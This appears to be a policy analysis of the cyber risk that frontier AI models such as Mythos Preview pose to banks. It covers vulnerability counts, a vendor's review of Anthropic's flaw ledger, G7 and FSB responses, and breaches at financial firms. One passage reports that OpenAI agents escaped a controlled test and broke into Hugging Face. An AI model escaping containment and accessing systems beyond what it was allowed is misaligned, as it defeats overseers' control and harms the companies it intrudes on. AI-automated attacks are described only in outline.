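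These tests show that a model can find a flaw, use it and carry on to the next step without much human help. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that models are good at this because an attack is a series of separate steps, and after each one the computer returns an error message or log entry that shows whether the step worked.

Tests with planted flaws always give the model something to find, though, while a model attacking a bank might search for days where no flaw exists. The Bank of England also noted in July that nobody was defending the simulated networks. A real bank's staff might notice the first stolen login and cut the intruder off. The results are therefore better evidence of an attacker's skill than of the chance that an attack on a bank would succeed.

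Some tests have also become too easy to measure whether a newer model is better. Mythos Preview, for example, scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of security tasks. Adrian and colleagues warn supervisors not to rely too much on such scores or on developers' assurances.

In July, OpenAI agents using newer models escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. Seers mentions the incident in a Reuters report on the risk to finance. The break-in partly answers the objection to simulated tests, because Hugging Face is a real company with real defences, though it may have been easier to enter than a bank.

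### More critical flaws in the catalogue

If models make flaws easier to find, the public catalogue of flaws should grow faster. Aldasoro and colleagues counted its critical entries (CVEs with a severity score of nine or more out of ten). Researchers and companies published about seven a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day from 1 April to 18 May 2026.

Each rise came after new AI tools for programmers appeared, and Aldasoro and colleagues suggest a possible link. They caution that the count also grows when more software is in use and when more people look for flaws. AI could raise the count by helping people find old flaws, which banks would much prefer, or by helping them write more code with new flaws in it.

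Anthropic's own open-source scan with Mythos Preview can't explain much of the latest rise. Ten extra critical flaws a day over those 48 days comes to about 480, but by 22 May only 65 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported from the scan had public advisories, and some of those were rated high rather than critical. Glasswing's partners and people using other models may have added more. Most of what Mythos Preview had found by then was still secret, so the April and May figures are too early to measure its effect.

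Aldasoro and colleagues also report that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the model's announcement. The Bank of England put the number of Firefox fixes at about 20 times the normal rate. The two may use different starting points, since the increase would look smaller if measured from an unusually busy month. Firefox is only one product, and its makers had early access to the model, so the figures are little guide to software whose makers did not.

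### Why shares in security companies fell

Shares in several cybersecurity companies, including the Glasswing partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although one might expect a more dangerous internet to bring them more business.

Aldasoro and colleagues tried to separate this fall from the general movement of the market. Using prices from before news of the model first leaked, they estimated how each share usually moved with the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. They counted only the movement that this pattern didn't explain. For example, if a share normally falls 1% when the index falls 1%, but falls 6% on a day when the index falls 1%, the unexplained part is 5 percentage points.

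Many people took the fall as a sign that investors expected the new models to make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a more benign possibility, that customers will need fewer of these products because the models help them defend themselves. Banks would be in more danger in the first case and better protected in the second. Security companies would lose sales in both, so the fall is better evidence of what investors feared for these companies than of how safe banks are. The measurements also cover only about a week after the launch.

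### Why a bank may search too little

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that companies may spend too little on finding and reporting flaws, because much of the benefit goes to others who use the same software. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 banks use the same open-source library. A thorough search of it would cost $300,000 and spare each bank an expected loss of $100,000. The search would reduce the banks' expected losses by $2 million in total, but no bank would pay $300,000 to save $100,000. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay only $15,000, but each would still prefer to let the other 19 pay.

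The same problem applies to reporting flaws. A bank that finds a flaw in the library can repair its own copy without telling anyone. Reporting it to the maintainers takes staff time and mostly helps other users, some of whom are competitors.

A bank may also neglect flaws in software that only it uses, because it doesn't pay for all the damage an outage causes. If an outage would cost the bank $10 million and its customers and other banks $40 million, the bank has reason to base its security spending on only the $10 million. Adrian and colleagues cite earlier research on this difference between private and public interests as a reason for governments to step in.

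Cheaper models should reduce part of the problem. If the search of the library cost $60,000, one bank would pay for it alone and the other 19 would benefit. But outside researchers may do less searching. Many companies pay them for each flaw they report, and Aldasoro and colleagues say most of these schemes are cutting payments now that AI can do much of the searching.

Aldasoro and colleagues see a case for coordinated scanning and information sharing. Anthropic's May figures suggest that scanning is no longer the main constraint, at least for open-source software, because some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. A joint fund that paid only for more scanning would add to their backlog. The case for coordination also applies to repairs, because every bank that uses a library benefits when a maintainer fixes it, but each would prefer that someone else paid. The 20 banks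 might therefore do better to spend some of their $300,000 on repairs.

### The G7 and the Financial Stability Board

The G7 had begun to coordinate before Anthropic published those figures. On 18 May its cyber experts finished an exercise that simulated a large attack on all seven countries at once, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 cross-border coordination exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors took part, and they plan to hold such exercises more often. An exercise of this size takes a long time to prepare, so its organisers probably planned it before the launch of Mythos Preview.

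The next day, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (2026) committed to strengthening the financial sector's preparedness. Their cyber experts would map the risks and opportunities that AI creates for security and, "where appropriate", share more information and identify good practices. The ministers referred to recent frontier models without naming any. Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026) records that Japan's finance minister, Katayama, named Mythos when describing the agreement to reporters.

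The commitment has no deadline and doesn't say what banks will receive. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026) of 17 June, the G7 leaders made much the same request of the cyber experts. They also asked ministers and central banks to keep discussing AI's risks with financial institutions and technology companies.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In April he said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". On 18 May, Palyekar and Parashuraman reported for Reuters, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic would brief the FSB's members at Bailey's request on the weaknesses Mythos Preview had found. The FSB said it welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other companies. Neither the FSB nor Anthropic has published an account of such a briefing.

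In June the FSB asked for comments on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, with a final version due in October. Two of the practices deal with cyber, technology and supplier risks. The FSB did not write the practices for the new dangers from frontier models or intend them as an international standard, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. They could help a bank decide how to use AI, which is a different problem from defending against attackers who use it.

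Bailey discussed the threat from attackers in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, which the FSB published on 31 August. He asked financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The IMF had feared such disruption in May. Bailey also wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines. His own institution, the Bank of England, had raised the same idea in July, so the letter brings it to a wider audience but is not independent support for it.

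News reports said Bailey had called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) is less clear, because the phrase directly follows a sentence about what frontier models can do and may mean only the most immediate concern about AI. The press release also warns at length about high share prices, borrowing by investors and government debt. A cyberattack during a fall in those markets would be more dangerous, because banks that needed cash would be selling bonds at already low prices.

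Bailey warned in the letter that many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models, and he asked governments to make safe release a priority. Aldasoro and colleagues had suggested in July that the operators of the most important payment and trading systems could help test new models in advance, which would give them time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tools. The FSB can recommend such an arrangement but can't require it, because its members supervise banks and markets, and most have no authority over the companies that build the models.

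## Fixes, exploited flaws and attacks on financial firms since May

Most of the warnings about Mythos rested on forecasts and simulated attacks. By early December 2026, they could also be compared with a record of repairs and real attacks. The most detailed review of the repairs is a harsh one from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities.

### VulnCheck's count

On 9 November 2026, VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, in which the researcher Patrick Garrity examined the public ledger where Anthropic tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. Garrity had also examined the ledger in September.

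| Anthropic's ledger | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates of other people's reports | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. The share of flaws reported to maintainers that were marked as fixed fell from about 9% to about 4%, partly because many of the newer reports were probably still within their 90-day deadline.

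Garrity keeps a separate list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. It had 442 entries by November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442.

VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits when people doubt an AI company's account of what is dangerous. But Garrity worked from public records and published the list, so anyone can check the counts.

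### Why the number of fixes is probably higher

Garrity's list suggests that 217 fixes is too low a count. It has twice as many CVEs as recorded fixes, and maintainers usually publish a CVE when they release a fix. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its ledger showed 202. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping, which is likely, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional large batches. The unannounced fixes that Anthropic mentioned in May would raise the total further. But even 442 fixes would be fewer than one in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

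The duplicates probably include more fixed flaws. Garrity counts them against Anthropic, but a patch protects a bank equally well whoever reported the flaw first. In September, 18 of the flaws revealed in the ledger had patches older than Anthropic's reports. The duplicates are also a warning that attackers might find the same flaws, since two researchers found them separately.

The ledger also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than the whole ledger records. According to Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026), a Microsoft paper of 2 December described 266 previously unknown flaws that the company had found with AI and has since patched. Microsoft had good reason to patch the flaws before publishing, so this patch rate is not typical, but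 it fits the earlier evidence that companies repair their own code faster than volunteers do.

Anthropic's explanation is that it has too few people to check what its models find. On 8 October it said people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws its models had found, Poireault reported. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. It also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves.

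This shifts work to people who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings turn out to be real. Garrity doubts that figure, partly because it rose while withdrawals and duplicates increased. Curl is only one project, and it is unusually well tested, so its results may be worse than average.

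The model also overrates severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer graded, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Banks may therefore face fewer urgent patches than the totals suggest, although a minor flaw can still matter as one step in a longer attack.

### How a wide gap can produce few attacks

Exploitation figures count only the flaws that someone has noticed attackers using, so they can stay low even when the patching gap is very wide.

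Most of the unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger are still secret, so an attacker would have to find one independently to exploit it. Even once a flaw is public, attackers have little reason to use it unless it gives access to many targets or a very valuable one, and they often have easier ways in, such as a stolen password. Some exploitation, particularly by spies, goes unnoticed, so the count of two is a minimum.

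The ledger also measures only how quickly maintainers write fixes, so Garrity's figures would not show if a bank were three months behind in installing ordinary patches.

Across all software, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026, according to a November article in Clubic. That share had barely changed, but the number recorded had more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November. That works out to about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. If AI were mostly finding obscure flaws that attackers couldn't use, the share should have fallen.

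Nobody knows in advance which flaws will be among the 1.4% that attackers exploit. If one recorded flaw in 20 affects software that a bank runs, its staff would have had about 2,500 flaws to deal with in 2025, including 35 that attackers would exploit somewhere. In 2026 they would have 5,000, including 70 that attackers will exploit. If the staff can still repair only 2,500 and choose at random, they would leave about 35 of the dangerous ones open. If they are good at predicting what attackers will use, they might leave only two or three. The doubling therefore makes good selection more valuable, even if the average flaw is no more dangerous than before.

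If the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic were typical, attackers would have exploited about six of them. The actual number is lower, but with such small numbers this could be chance. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the flaws published in the autumn.

### Breaches at four financial firms

Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to The Paypers. That was 52% more than in May, the previous peak of the past 18 months, which implies 25 incidents in May. The highest monthly total in those five years must therefore have come more than 18 months ago, before Mythos. The Paypers does not break down the incidents by cause, so it is unclear how many involved AI or a missing patch.

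Four firms disclosed breaches between late November and early December. None has said that AI or an unpatched flaw contributed, and the public accounts contain no evidence of either.

- Best Egg, an American online lender that Barclays bought in 2026, lost records on 791,852 people, including Social Security numbers and the accounts they used to repay loans. The intruder was in its money-management app on 25 and 26 October. The company has not said how the intruder got in, but it ruled out a supplier, according to The Paypers' *Barclays’ Best Egg data breach exposes 792.000 records* (2026). Infobae's *Una filtración en la financiera Best Egg expuso datos* (2026) reports that Best Egg had seen no fraud connected with its customers' online accounts.
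- Azalea Investment Management, in Singapore, learned on 26 November that somebody had entered its systems. The breach affected about 87,000 people.
- UOB Kay Hian, a Singapore brokerage, discovered a breach on 30 November that may have exposed the data of about 85,000 people, including some clients' holdings and transactions. It found no sign that the intruder had taken passwords or moved clients' money, according to CNA's *UOB Kay Hian, Azalea customers' assets safe following cybersecurity incidents*.
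- BRED Banque Populaire, a French bank, detected an attack on 1 December and has not said how the attackers got in. Hürriyet Daily News' *French bank hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that it had found no losses or fraudulent transactions.

The Business Times' *UOB-Kay Hian and Azalea hit by data breaches* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore said attackers with AI tools were behind a global rise in breaches. The authority did not say that such tools were used against Azalea or UOB Kay Hian, and it was still working with both firms to find the causes. Since September, incident reports from organisations of all kinds in Singapore have run at three times the January-to-August average, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *大华继显与Azalea相继遭网络攻击* ("UOB Kay Hian and Azalea hit by cyberattacks one after the other").

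BRED itself caused the interruption that customers noticed, by closing its website and app to prevent fraud. It began restoring them on 3 December. The bank said the data leak involved fewer than 3% of its customers, according to the Cypriot news site Politis. That would be at most about 51,000 people, far fewer than the shutdown affected. BRED put security first in the choice the ESRB described between cutting off an intruder and keeping a service running.

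### The theft at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa

A month earlier, another French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, had suffered a much more expensive attack, in which thieves took about €100 million from the bank's own account, roughly 1% of its capital. In an AFP interview carried by Boursorama's *Arkéa : le président décrit une cyberattaque "inédite en termes de sophistication"*, its chairman, Julien Carmona, said advanced AI had very probably helped the thieves.

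Carmona may be right, but the bank has published no evidence for the claim. The Russian article *ИИ помог украсть 100 млн евро?* ("Did AI help steal 100 million euros?", 2026) points out that Carmona did not say what the AI had done, and that criminals had used all the main elements of the attack before.

The attackers came in through a supplier. Arkéa noticed the break-in at the supplier on 27 October and cut the connection at once, but the attackers had already collected what they needed, and the thefts began on 1 November. Arkéa has not said whether they got into the supplier through an unpatched flaw. If they did, faster patching at Arkéa would not have stopped them.

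Antoine Hautin of the security consultancy Almond wanted to know whether the same supplier served other banks, as Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa : les questions en suspens après la cyberattaque* reports. Arkéa has not named the supplier, so outsiders cannot tell. BRED told AFP there was "no comparison" between the two attacks.

### The FBI's notice

The best evidence that AI has helped attackers break into financial firms comes from the FBI. On 13 November it warned that various groups had been using an AI-driven tool, originally published for security testing, in attacks on finance and many other industries since at least August. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that one campaign against South Korean financial institutions had exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

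IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that, in the fastest cases, attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. It adds that the South Korean institutions lacked basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI made these attacks faster, but the FBI did not attribute them to newly discovered flaws of the kind Mythos Preview finds, and better login checks might have stopped them.

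ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to others. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). This supports Aldasoro and colleagues' argument that low prices widen the range of targets. It also means that limiting access to the best models would have done little to prevent these attacks.

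The number of attacks is harder to establish. In one campaign, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Some reports present that figure as the number of breaches, but IBTimes UK notes that it covers only attempts.

### Outages and attacks on suppliers

On 16 November, customers of several large American banks had trouble using their accounts or making payments, and many suspected a cyberattack. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its hardware systems and said there was no evidence of an attack. It said other banks' payments might have slowed only if they involved Chase, according to IBTimes UK's *Are US Banks Under Cyberattack?*

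Six days later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a fuller explanation. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he said that AI had led banks to patch their systems, that patches "may cause a glitch", and that this had happened at JPMorgan. He compared the glitch to a sore arm after a vaccination. JPMorgan's statement mentions a bug but not a patch, so his account still needs confirming. If he is right, the outage is the kind of patching accident that the Bank of England and the ESRB warned about in July.

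Other outages that autumn disrupted air travel, email and hotel bookings. WOKV's *JPMorganChase reports cyberattack on third-party service providers* (2026) says American officials continued to say there was no evidence that cyberattacks had caused the outages.

Attacks did reach banks through their suppliers in the same week. JPMorgan said on 19 November that attackers had taken marketing data from its suppliers, and that the theft was unrelated to the outage. Visa and Mastercard reported similar incidents at their suppliers and said their own networks were unaffected, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*.

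On 17 November, attackers exploited a flaw in a product from Optimizely, which helps companies test and personalise their websites, and tampered with some customers' pages. Black Enterprise's *Bank Glitches And A Massive Cyberattack Put Americans’ Money And Personal Data* (2026) reports that 178 organisations used the technology, including the bank HSBC and the credit agency Equifax. Only Optimizely could repair the product, so customers could do little except stop using it. Equifax did so and found no sign of a break-in. It is unclear whether HSBC's pages were altered, whether a patch existed before the attack, or whether AI helped anyone find the flaw.

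### Was the alarm overstated?

Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities, but argues that seven months of results from Mythos do not match what Anthropic said at the launch. He says its CVEs are a tiny part of the year's total, attackers have used almost none of them, and the volunteers the project was supposed to help have had to do the checking.

Alexandre Dieulangard, who runs the security company Citalid, argues in Alliancy's *Cyberattaque chez Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* that attacks like the €100 million Arkéa theft show how well banks protect their computer systems, because the attackers target the procedures for approving transactions rather than the systems themselves. This is somewhat reassuring about banks' own code, but less so about their exposure to theft.

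The known attacks give the sceptics more support. Most attackers whose route is public came through a supplier or exploited missing basic protections, problems that banks had long before Mythos. Khaleej Times mentions an Australian case from 2023 in which 1,598 accounts at one bank shared the password 123456. The bank's regulator found fault with this, and the bank was fined A$8 million in November 2026.

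The alarm may have prevented attacks by prompting banks to hire people, repair flaws and tighten their defences before attackers caught up. A flaw that a bank closed in May cannot appear in a list of November's attacks. This explanation is plausible for JPMorgan and Bank of America, but outsiders can't test it because neither bank publishes what it repaired. It also explains little about VulnCheck's wider figures, which cover attacks on every kind of organisation, most of which had neither Mythos nor a thousand extra contractors.

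A better reply is that the attacks have been delayed. Pontus Johnson, a professor at Sweden's KTH university and co-founder of a security company, says very few people know how to hack, which has limited the number of attacks. AI could end that shortage. Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-attacker* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that on 16 November Google's threat intelligence unit described the first hackers it had seen using AI both to search for flaws and to exploit them with no human involvement. On 2 December, Brazil's central bank warned that AI was leaving institutions less time to fix flaws.

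The timing fits this reply. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027, so its forecast implied a fairly quiet autumn. But sceptics would have predicted a quiet autumn too, and "attackers are late" can explain away any number of quiet months. That explanation will no longer be good by the second half of 2027, and if the number of exploited flaws has stopped growing by then, the sceptics will have a much stronger case than their opponents.

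Banks may have a long wait before their defences catch up. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), Noa Hen, co-founder of Alt Security, says companies receive so many reports of flaws that "they can't fix it all". She expects corporate systems to take another three to five years to become resilient, mainly because so much old technology has to be replaced. If her estimate and Anthropic's forecast are right, attackers would have the better tools by mid-2027 at the latest, and many companies would still be replacing old systems in 2030.
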